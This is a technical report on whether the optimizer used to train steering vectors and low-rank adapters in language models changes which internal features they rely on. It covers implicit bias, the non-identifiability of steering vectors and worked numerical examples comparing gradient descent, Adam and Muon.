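# Does the choice of optimizer change which internal features steering vectors and adapters use?

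## What is being trained, and what would it mean for the optimizer to change the features used?

Steering vectors and low-rank adapters are two ways to change a finished language model's behavior using little compute. Both are interventions, meaning small trained changes to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the few new parameters step by step until the model produces the text its developers want. Researchers use interventions to make a model refuse harmful requests or take on a persona, and they also study the results. If adding a vector makes a model refuse, the vector may be the model's own representation of refusal, but this is less certain if another optimizer, given the same data, would have found a different vector that works just as well.

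### Activations and features

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, turns each token of text (a word or part of one) into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. The vectors produced along the way are the model's activations. Each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the total at any depth is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers communicate only through this stream, which each layer reads from with one linear map and writes to with another. The number of entries in the vector is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

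Meaning in the residual stream attaches to directions rather than to individual coordinates. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear picture in which each property of the input has its own direction, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its property is present. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives the vector for "queen".

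They admit that "feature" is hard to define and weigh three working definitions without committing to one. In this report, a feature is a direction in activation space that carries a property the model uses. A direction that correlates with politeness, for example, is not a feature in this sense if no later layer uses it.

Their paper also shows, in small networks on synthetic data, that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions, an arrangement they call superposition. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. If large models work this way too, as they hypothesized, then a vector that changes one feature also slightly changes many others, and two vectors could have the same effect on the target feature while changing different sets of other features.

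### The two interventions

A steering vector v is a fixed vector that researchers add to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

α sets the strength of the shift, which is the same for every prompt and, usually, at every token. In a model of width 4,096, v has 4,096 numbers.

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix W and add a product of two thin matrices:

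W ← W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096, where the rank r is small. Together, B and A have r × (4,096 + 4,096) entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 at this width as its example, which gives 1/256 as many entries as W.

| What training adjusts, at width 4,096 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 |
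| LoRA adapter of rank 1 on one square matrix | 8,192 |
| LoRA adapter of rank 8 on one square matrix | 65,536 |
| The whole matrix | 16,777,216 |

In practice, people attach adapters to many matrices at once. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put a rank-4 adapter on the attention output matrix of every layer that has one. In a 32-layer model of width 4,096 with square output matrices, these adapters would have about a million parameters in total, the same number as 256 steering vectors.

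Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training starts from the unchanged model. Only B changes on the first step, because the gradient for A is multiplied by B, which is still zero. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant divided by r. With Adam, changing that constant has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate.

An adapter's effect varies with the input, unlike that of a plain steering vector. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter's contribution for input x is b(a·x). It measures how far x points along a, then adds that much of b. Features can therefore enter an adapter through what it reads (a) or what it writes (b), whereas a plain steering vector only writes. Lowet and Kurzeja also train a hybrid, a vector whose strength at each token depends on the current activation.

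### Some steering vectors involve no optimizer

A common recipe for a steering vector needs no training. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, for instance harmful ones that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers, average the activations at some layer over each set, and subtract:

v = mean(h on the first set) − mean(h on the second set)

Computing this vector involves no loss to minimize and no sequence of steps, so the choice of optimizer cannot affect it. The same prompts, layer and token positions always give the same vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its optimization-free methods include differences of means and principal components. Its directly optimized methods include a plain additive vector, fitted to example responses by gradient steps on a language-modelling loss. The paper compared 23 methods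 on two Gemma 2 models, and the learned interventions tended to offer a better tradeoff between the intended effect and side effects.

Lowet and Kurzeja report one case where training a vector and extracting one from prompts gave different directions. The directions that their hybrid vectors read and write are orthogonal to the ones they found for simple refusals. But they trained the hybrids with AdamW on ethical advice and stories, and took the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. Because both the data and the method differed, the gap can't be attributed to the optimizer. Showing an effect of the optimizer requires comparing trained vectors or adapters that differ only in the optimizer used.

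### Three update rules

Write θ for the parameters, g for the gradient of the training loss with respect to them, and η for the learning rate. Gradient descent is one line:

θ ← θ − ηg

It keeps the gradient's proportions, so a parameter with ten times the slope moves ten times as far.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

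m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√ŝ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and ŝ = s/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for the fact that both averages start at zero, t counts the steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, which evens out the steps across parameters. Kingma and Ba show that η roughly caps the step for any one parameter, and that multiplying all the gradients by a constant changes nothing, since the constant cancels. On the very first step m̂ is g and √ŝ is the absolute value of g, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly η, up or down. That is sign descent, a method that moves every parameter by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and theorists often study it as a simplified Adam. (AdamW, the usual choice for fine-tuning, is Adam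 with a separate term that shrinks the weights.)

Muon, from Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, works on a whole matrix at a time. Any matrix splits into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength, its singular value. In the notation of Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, with G for the gradient of a weight matrix W:

M ← βM + G, where M = UΣVᵀ

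W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Muon keeps the directions in U and V and discards the strengths in Σ, so all the directions present in the averaged gradient get steps of about the same size. Implementations approximate UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, five by default in PyTorch's *Muon*.

Starting from the same weights and data, gradient descent, Adam and Muon can differ on the first step in how much they change a weight matrix along each direction. Suppose the gradient has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 and 1, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Gradient descent keeps that 3-to-1 ratio. Adam replaces every entry by its sign, which gives a matrix of ones with singular values 2 and 0, so the step does not change the weights along the weaker direction. Muon gives the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, so the step changes the weights equally along both directions.

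Adam works entry by entry, so its behavior depends on the coordinate system, and the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Muon is designed for matrices. Jordan and colleagues recommend AdamW for vectors, and PyTorch's implementation of Muon accepts only two-dimensional parameters. A steering vector treated as a one-column matrix would have a single singular value, so Muon would reduce to gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step length. The relevant comparison for steering vectors is therefore between Adam and gradient descent, while Muon becomes relevant for adapters.

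### Implicit bias

Optimizers that take different steps can still reach the same solution. If only one setting of the parameters fits the data best, every optimizer that converges to the best fit will end there. When many settings fit equally well, different optimizers can reach different ones. An optimizer's tendency to reach one kind of solution among them is called its implicit bias.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, work through the cleanest case, linear regression with fewer examples than parameters. Infinitely many parameter settings bring the loss to zero. Gradient descent, if it converges to one of them, converges to the one nearest its starting point in ordinary distance, whatever the step size. The reason is short. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters can only move within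 the space that those inputs span, and from any starting point exactly one perfect fit lies within reach. Nothing in the loss asks for the nearest solution. The preference comes entirely from the update rule, and *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), on the matching result for classification, warns that switching to a method like Adam changes it. (One way to see why is that each optimizer takes the steepest step under its own measure of length.)

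The same optimizer can also reach different solutions under two parameterizations of the same function, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any claim about an optimizer's implicit bias as incomplete until it specifies the parameterization. In LoRA, for example, running Adam on B and A separately is a different procedure from running Adam on their product.

### Three meanings of "different features"

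Suppose two optimizers train the same kind of intervention on the same data, and researchers compare the results at the same training loss (matched loss) so that they don't mistake one optimizer's faster progress for a different solution. Saying that the two interventions "use different features" could then mean that their parameters (v, or B and A) differ, that they push the model's activations in different directions, or that the two resulting models behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

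Two adapters can have different parameters and still use the same features and produce the same outputs. Take an adapter of rank 2 that acts on two features, formality and French, with one coordinate for each. In one run, B and A are both the two-by-two identity matrix. In another, B is a rotation by 45 degrees and A is the reverse rotation. Someone who read the columns of B as features would find formality and French in the first adapter and two blends of them in the second. But the rotations cancel, so the product BA is the identity in both runs and the two models behave identically on every input. This is a latent rotation, and every adapter of rank 2 or more allows infinitely many of them.

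Steering vectors have no such hidden freedom, because v is itself the change in activations at its layer. But two different vectors still produce the same model output if they differ only along a direction that no later layer uses.

Two adapters can use different features even if they behave identically on every training prompt. Suppose every training prompt is a polite medical question, and two rank-1 adapters each learn to add a direction b that makes the model recommend seeing a doctor. One adapter reads the direction for medicine and the other reads the direction for politeness. The two features always appear together at equal strength in training, so both adapters add exactly b and produce the same activations and loss. No measurement of outputs or activations on the training prompts alone could therefore distinguish them. On a blunt medical question, however, only the adapter that reads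 medicine adds b, and on a polite question about cooking, only the one that reads politeness does.

A low cosine similarity between two trained vectors means that they point in very different directions, but it doesn't show that the difference matters to the rest of the network. Similar behavior on the training data is weak evidence that the two vectors use the same features.

### Does the optimizer change more than speed?

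The usual view of optimizers comes from convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Every sound method reaches the bottom, so the methods differ only in speed. Extending this view to neural networks was somewhat reasonable, because large networks train reliably and research suggested that their local minima perform about equally well.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that picturing the loss as a single bowl has led the field to judge optimizers almost entirely on speed. A neural network's loss has more than one minimum, and different optimizers take different paths and can settle in different minima, which can differ qualitatively even when their loss is the same. The researchers argue that the architecture fixes which functions a network could express, while the optimizer helps determine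 which of these training can reach. They want optimizers to be designed for the solutions they produce, even if training is somewhat slower.

Pascanu and colleagues' main demonstration uses small networks that learn three scrambled versions of the MNIST handwritten-digit task one after another. They compare plain stochastic gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that, unlike Adam, accounts for how parameters interact. All three start from identical weights in each of ten trials, with settings tuned separately. The Shampoo networks forgot less of the earlier tasks, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. In a second experiment, which trained the network on digits two classes at a time, Adam kept high accuracy only on the last pair. Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate the difference. Pascanu and colleagues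 present their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, which seems right. The examples make the general claim believable but don't show how large the effect is in a language model.

They answer two objections. The first is that changing how the model is parameterized could achieve whatever a new optimizer achieves, so there is no need to change the optimizer. They accept the equivalence but reply that nobody can redesign a large pretrained model after the fact, whereas anyone who fine-tunes it, including someone training a steering vector, can choose the optimizer. The second objection is that a system should learn its structure from data, without hand-built preferences. They reply that every optimizer already brings some preference, so it is better to know which.

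Their contrast between convex and non-convex problems is a little too simple, because different optimizers can reach different solutions even on a convex problem if it has more than one best solution. The regression problem that Gunasekar and colleagues analysed is convex, but many solutions achieve the same minimum loss, and the optimizer affects which one training reaches.

More recent comparisons also support the general position, some more strongly than others. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that stochastic gradient descent and a version of L-BFGS, a method that uses curvature, reach clearly separate sets of solutions. However, the separation was sharpest when L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss, so part of it may reflect how far training went rather than the optimizer. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study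 of financial time series, is less affected by this problem because the optimizer determined which function the network learned even when test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

None of these experiments starts where an intervention does, with a frozen language model and no change applied. It isn't clear that the choice of optimizer can much affect which steering vector training finds. Lowet and Kurzeja trained on about 45 million tokens per corpus, which a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot fit exactly, so a single vector might in principle minimize the loss. But the loss might instead be nearly flat in thousands of directions that the later layers hardly use, and we can't tell which is true by counting parameters.

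## How many different steering vectors do the same job?

The optimizer can affect which steering vector training finds only if several vectors fit the data about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many always do. If they are right, a model's outputs can never reveal which of these vectors is the model's own representation of honesty or formality. Their mathematics is correct for small steering vectors, but it requires directions that have no effect on the outputs, and their experiments mostly show directions with a small effect.

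### The null-space argument

Take one prompt and one layer. The later layers turn the activation h into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. If a push αv is small, its effect on the logits is close to linear:

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate of the activation changes. Now suppose that a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then

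J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on every logit. So does v + βv₀ for any number β, which makes infinitely many vectors that point in different directions. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J. Its dimension is the model's width minus the rank of J, where the rank counts the independent ways in which a push can change the logits. If the outputs depend only on the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional activation, for example, the third coordinate of v can take any value.

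The match is only first-order, and the error grows with the square of α, so two vectors that agree at small α can have different effects at large α. The argument also needs J to have a nontrivial null space, which isn't guaranteed because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has coordinates. J can therefore have full rank, in which case only the zero vector satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank of J is low, meaning that most directions change the logits too little to matter.

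They estimated how many directions are inert from activations, without computing J. They ran 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a width of 4,096, they found 57 to 63 such directions, depending on the layer. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has a width of 2,048, they found 116 to 139. They called the rest inert, and put it at about 94% of the space in Llama and 86–88% in Qwen. (Their own formula gives about 98.5% and 93–94%. The published figures come out only if both widths are 1,000.)

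This method would find a large inert space in almost any model. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's directions would look inert even if the model used all of them. Steering along a direction can also have a large effect even if activations rarely vary in that direction. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimated space matches the null space of J.

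*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares two changes to the activations at an early layer. One fully randomizes the roughly four dimensions most closely tied to the next token, and the other halves the activation along thousands of remaining dimensions. Both shifted the next-token distribution by about the same amount. Each of the remaining dimensions matters little by itself, but together they have a substantial effect.

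How strongly a model's output responds to a change in its activations also seems to vary by degree across directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that uniformly random directions affect the output less than random directions that follow the statistics of real activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes models as more sensitive along some directions than others. A steering vector's training loss is therefore probably nearly flat in many directions but exactly flat in few or none.

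### Tests with random orthogonal vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v as the mean difference between activations on 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added v at the middle layer and used a classifier to score the model's replies to 100 new prompts. They repeated this with v plus a random unit vector orthogonal to v. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

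| Comparison | Size of Cohen's d, across traits and models |
|---|---|
| v and v plus a random orthogonal vector, average of 10 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| The same, average of 50 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| The same, on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres | up to about 0.7 |
| v and a vector from principal component analysis | up to 0.25 |

The values near 0.7 were for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. The researchers attribute these values to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's d divides the difference in mean scores by the spread of the scores, so more noise would, if anything, make a real difference look smaller.

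Most of the other differences are small, but the added vector may also have been small compared with v. The paper doesn't give the length of v. If v has length 1, like the added vector, then v and the sum have a cosine of 0.71 and point in different directions. If v has length 5, the cosine is 0.98 and they are almost the same vector.

A push of length 1 is also small compared with the activation itself. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured activations of length about 10 at a nearby layer of the same Llama model. They pushed by a tenth of that length along the mean differences for truthfulness and sentiment, directions that do steer the model. The model's predictions on neutral sentences changed by only 0.0013 to 0.0016 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.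 A small effect from a push of length 1 is therefore weak evidence that the push lies in the null space.

An appendix to Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper has a better test, in which each orthogonal vector is as long as v. A vector in the null space would leave the logits unchanged, but these vectors moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did.

The researchers emphasize a different comparison, in which adding the orthogonal vector changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But a gap like this would appear even without a null space, because replacing v removes one vector and adds another, which moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding one vector does. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio of the first change to the second would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. In Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama it was lower,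 between 0.47 and 0.68, as expected if v affects the logits more than a random direction does.

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the random vector, unlike v, changes many logits in ways that are scattered over the vocabulary and don't consistently favor, say, formal words over informal ones. This is plausible and would explain why the trait scores barely moved. But then the two vectors are equivalent only as measured by a classifier for one trait. The usual training loss for a steering vector depends on the probability of every token in the example responses, so it can differ between vectors that the classifier scores the same.

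The comparison with principal component analysis (PCA) has a different problem. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, and *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) explains why that direction can differ from the mean shift between two sets of examples. The cosines between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. The −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where the difference between the two steered models was small (Cohen's d of 0.19). These results don't establish that vectors pointing in largely opposite directions can make text equally positive, because a principal component's reverse fits the data just as well and the paper states no rule for choosing the sign. The effect sizes also compare one steered model with another, never with the unsteered model, so they would be small even if both vectors barely changed sentiment.

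### More than 800 orthogonal vectors that write code

In 2024, a researcher looked for vectors equivalent to one of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. They used gradient descent to train a second vector to produce the same average activations eight layers later on a single prompt, projecting it after every step to keep it orthogonal to the first. They then repeated this, requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. After more than 800 vectors, new ones still made the model answer in code.

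Commenters suggested that the model might have only one code direction, d, and that each of the vectors might contain a little of it. Pythagoras' theorem limits how much. If u₁ to uₙ are orthogonal unit vectors and d is a unit vector, then

(u₁·d)² + (u₂·d)² + … + (uₙ·d)² ≤ 1

because the left side is the squared length of the part of d that lies in the space the vectors span. Each u·d is a cosine. If 800 vectors all have the same cosine c with d, then 800c² ≤ 1, so c is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A cosine of 0.3, one commenter's first guess, would allow only 11 vectors.

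A cosine of 0.035 is tiny, since a random direction in the model's 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.022 with d. But the new vectors had lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those that the researcher shrank to length 7 no longer produced code. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along d. The original vector would have the same component if its cosine with d were only 0.1.

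So the commenters' explanation works if the original vector was poorly aligned with the code direction, d. If their cosine were 0.9, the original would contain 6.3 units of d, and 800 vectors orthogonal to it could contain only about 0.3 units each. That would be too little for a shared direction to explain why they worked, at least if effects are roughly linear. Poor alignment is plausible because the original came from a search for any vector that strongly changed later activations, without using examples of code.

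If the vectors share a direction, averaging them should preserve it. The average of the first 20 made the model refuse the request instead of writing code, but averaging can also shrink vectors. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of equal length is less than a quarter as long as each one. When the researcher scaled the averages back up, the model wrote code again. The same test gave mixed results for the other behaviors the researcher tried, so one shared direction may not be the whole explanation.

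Sadeghi and Becker found more systematic evidence for a shared direction. For each of two concepts in three models, they compared 14 directions, ranging from ones that best detect the concept to the mean difference. They scaled the directions so that each disturbed neutral text equally. The steering effect largely followed how much of the mean difference each scaled direction contained, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 between the predicted and measured effects.

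They also found an exception. They took a direction for "I don't know" answers from Qwen3.5-9B and mapped it linearly to Gemma-3-12B. The mapped direction had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own mean difference, but it still produced 40% of the increase in such answers on questions where the model was unsure. A random direction had much less effect. One possible reason is that a large part of Gemma's mean difference has no steering effect, as they found for truthfulness and sentiment. This is close to what the null-space argument describes, and it means that two directions can share an active part even when their cosine is low or negative.

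### Vectors from different prompts and different training runs

Changing the prompt format also changes the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed mean differences for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven prompt formats that differed in whether they included an instruction, five examples or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behavior had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across formats. With 200 or more examples, repeated vectors from one format had cosines above 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between formats.

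Despite these differences, every format shifted answers toward the target behaviors on average, and no format was consistently best. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others. The formats agreed much less on individual questions, and for some pairs of formats the correlation was negative. Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the format. Two of Braun's vectors can therefore have the same average effect while succeeding on different questions, and a loss that scores each example separately could distinguish them.

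Cosines are even harder to interpret between vectors from different layers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector from a very early layer of Gemma-3 12B did not align with any of the vectors from other datasets, but it still worked on one of those datasets. Each layer transforms its input, so two vectors added at different layers could point in different directions and still end up changing the same feature.

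These comparisons provide little evidence about training, since Braun and Venkatesh and Kurapath computed their vectors directly from activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, did train steering vectors. In one task, Gemma 3 12B had to learn what a numerical function does from examples that called it only by a random six-letter name. The researchers added the vector only at the tokens of that name. Five runs on the same function with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

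The trained vectors also had low cosine similarity with an obvious candidate, the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on its codename. Yet that vector also worked well when Wang and colleagues added it at early layers. If the five trained vectors fit the data about equally well, many different vectors could fit the data, and changing the seed was enough to change which one training found. A comparison of optimizers would therefore need several seeds for each. Otherwise, a difference between a vector trained with Adam and one trained with gradient descent might be due to the seed alone.

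### Why varied training data leave less choice

The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so a change to v that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. For two vectors to match on every training prompt, to first order, their difference v₀ must satisfy

J(x₁)v₀ = 0, J(x₂)v₀ = 0, …, J(xₙ)v₀ = 0

v₀ must lie in every prompt's null space. Adding a prompt either shrinks the intersection of these null spaces or leaves it unchanged.

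Suppose an activation has three coordinates. On English prompts the output depends only on the first two, and on French prompts only on the last two. Training on English prompts alone leaves the third coordinate of the steering vector v free. Training on both English and French prompts leaves no direction free.

The same reasoning applies to directions that are nearly flat. The total disturbance v₀ causes grows roughly with the sum of the squared lengths of J(x)v₀ over all the training prompts. These terms are never negative, so they can't cancel, and a direction is nearly flat only if it has little effect on every prompt.

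Venkatesh and Kurapath object that more data won't help if every prompt depends on the same few directions. That is true, but they assume that prompts share these directions rather than measuring whether they do. In their illustration, they assign every Qwen prompt the same 139 active directions. Later layers respond differently to different contexts, so it would be surprising if the null spaces matched exactly across a varied training set.

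Some directions might still have no effect in any context. No amount of data would determine a steering vector's components along them, but those components wouldn't affect the model's behavior either. The components that matter are along directions that have no effect on the training prompts but do affect other prompts, and narrow datasets probably leave the most of these directions. In the English and French example, two optimizers could reach the same training loss on English prompts with different third coordinates, and the steered models would then answer differently in French.

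## Which solution does each optimizer prefer when many fit?

When the training data leave a direction free, the update rule determines whether the parameters move along it. If the free direction is a single coordinate, as in the English and French example, gradient descent and Adam both leave that coordinate at its starting value, because its gradient is zero on every training prompt. They reach different solutions when the free direction mixes several coordinates, as it usually does in a real model, whose coordinates have no special meaning.

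### Steepest descent under three measures of size

For a small step d, the loss changes by about g·d, which adds up each parameter's slope times its movement. This estimate, the linearized loss, keeps falling as the step gets longer, so there is a best step only if something limits the step's size:

minimize g·d over all steps d with ‖d‖ ≤ η

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a vector or matrix, and the allowed steps form a ball under that norm. This method is called steepest descent. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024, *Old Optimizer, New Norm*) show that several well-known optimizers solve this problem under different norms when their running averages are turned off. They penalize step size instead of setting a hard limit, which gives the same directions.

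Gradient descent measures a step by its ordinary Euclidean length. Among steps of equal length, the one that points directly against the gradient lowers g·d the most:

d = −ηg/‖g‖

Plain gradient descent takes this direction too, but makes the length of the step proportional to the length of the gradient.

Sign descent measures a step by its largest entry. Each entry can then lie anywhere between −η and η, whatever the others do, so the best choice for every parameter is to move the full distance against its own slope:

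dᵢ = −η sign(gᵢ)

When the limit on a step applies to each parameter separately, a parameter with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a large slope, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move. When the limit is on the step's Euclidean length, it does, so gradient descent moves the steepest parameters farthest.

Muon measures a matrix step by its largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Write the gradient as G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with one term for each singular value. A step D then changes the linearized loss by

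σ₁(u₁ᵀDv₁) + σ₂(u₂ᵀDv₂) + …

If D stretches no vector by more than a factor of η, no term in parentheses can be below −η. The step D = −ηUVᵀ, which is Muon's update without momentum, brings every term to −η. Weak directions get as large a step as strong ones, for the same reason that small slopes get as large a step as steep ones under sign descent.

Bernstein and Newhouse argue that the norm should suit the layer. The spectral norm makes sense for a linear layer because it limits how much the layer's output can change for an input of a given length. For a linear model with squared error, they prove an upper bound on the loss that depends on the spectral norm of the weight change. They leave open exactly what the running averages contribute.

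### One example with many exact fits

The smallest problem in which these preferences matter has two parameters and one training example. Let the model's output be w·x, the input x = (3, 1), the target 1, and the loss ½(w·x − 1)². Every w on the line 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the example exactly. The gradient is (w·x − 1) times (3, 1), so until the model fits the example, the gradient points along (3, 1) or in the opposite direction.

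Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent moves in the direction (3, 1) until it meets the line at (0.3, 0.1). Sign descent raises both parameters by the same amount at every step and meets the line at (0.25, 0.25). Muon takes the same path as gradient descent, because w has only one row.

| | Sign descent | Gradient descent and Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Largest entry | 0.25 | 0.3 |
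| Euclidean length | 0.354 | 0.316 |
| Output on the training input (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output on (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Output on (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Of the solutions that fit the training data exactly, each method finds the one that is smallest by its own measure. Suppose the two coordinates represent how medical and how polite a prompt is, and the training prompt is strongly medical and mildly polite. On a polite, nonmedical prompt, (0, 1), the model trained with sign descent gives an output 2.5 times as large as the other model's, and the training data doesn't determine which output is right.

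The two solutions differ by (−0.05, 0.15), which lies along the free direction (−1, 3). Gradient descent never moves in that direction because the gradient has no component along it. Taking the signs of the gradient turns (3, 1) into (1, 1), which has a component along the free direction.

Qu and colleagues prove the general version for one input x and a target y that can have several entries. Starting from zero, sign descent converges to

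W = y sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries. No exact fit has a smaller largest entry (their Theorem 3.1). Muon converges to

W = yxᵀ / ‖x‖₂²

where ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean length of x, and no exact fit has a smaller spectral norm (their Theorem 3.2). They use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam, and a Muon without momentum that computes UVᵀ exactly.

Both theorems need step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity. The steps must shrink because sign descent doesn't otherwise slow down as it approaches a fit. With a constant step of 0.1, the two parameters in the example rise from 0 to 0.3, then alternate between 0.2 and 0.3, so the output jumps between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of settling at 1. Shrinking steps make these jumps shrink to zero, and the infinite total ensures that the parameters can reach the solution.

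The results also hold for fine-tuning a single linear layer on one example. The change to the pretrained matrix follows the same formulas, with y replaced by the gap between the target and the pretrained matrix's output. So the optimizer keeps the change small by its own measure, however large the pretrained weights are.

The theorems support weaker conclusions about Muon than they seem to. With one example, the gradient has only one nonzero singular value, so Muon has nothing to equalize, and gradient descent converges to the same matrix. Other solutions can also share that matrix's spectral norm, which is the smallest possible. If x and y are both (1, 0), every diagonal matrix with entries 1 and c, where c is between −1 and 1, fits exactly and has a spectral norm of 1. Muon reaches the one with c = 0, which also has the smallest Euclidean norm.

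With several examples, steepest descent on squared error doesn't always find the exact fit nearest its starting point under its own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues show this in a problem with three parameters and a norm between the sum of absolute values and Euclidean length. The solution depended on the step size, and even infinitely small steps didn't lead to the nearest fit. Gradient descent starting from zero, by contrast, reaches the same solution with or without momentum, and with full batches or small ones. The solutions (0.25, 0.25) and (0.3, 0.1) show the kind of difference to expect between sign descent and gradient descent, but nobody can calculate the result for a real dataset by finding the smallest solution under a norm.

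### One step on a weight matrix

To separate Muon from gradient descent, the gradient needs at least two nonzero singular values. Take

G = [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Its singular values are 4 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). As in the earlier two-by-two example, gradient descent's step keeps the gradient's ratio (here 4:1), Muon's has a ratio of 1:1, and sign descent's, a matrix of ones, has a ratio of 2:0.

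Each of these steps lowers the linearized loss the most for its size, as measured by its own norm. The table shows how much all three steps lower that loss when scaled to size 1 under each norm.

| Measure that limits the step to size 1 | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of all the entries | **4.12** | 4.00 | 3.54 |
| Largest entry | 6.80 | **8.00** | 5.00 |
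| Largest singular value | 4.25 | 4.00 | **5.00** |

Sign descent is only 3% worse than gradient descent by Euclidean length, even though it ignores one of the two directions. So two optimizers can lower the loss at nearly the same rate while changing the weights in quite different ways.

Now describe the same layer in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, with one axis along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The gradient becomes

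G = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]

The layer computes the same function as before. Gradient descent again takes a step with a ratio of 4:1 and Muon one with a ratio of 1:1, and rotating these steps back gives exactly the steps from the original coordinates. Sign descent now takes the identity matrix as its step, since the sign of 0 is 0. Its ratio goes from 2:0 to 1:1, so it changes the weights equally along both directions, whereas in the original coordinates it made no change along the weaker one.

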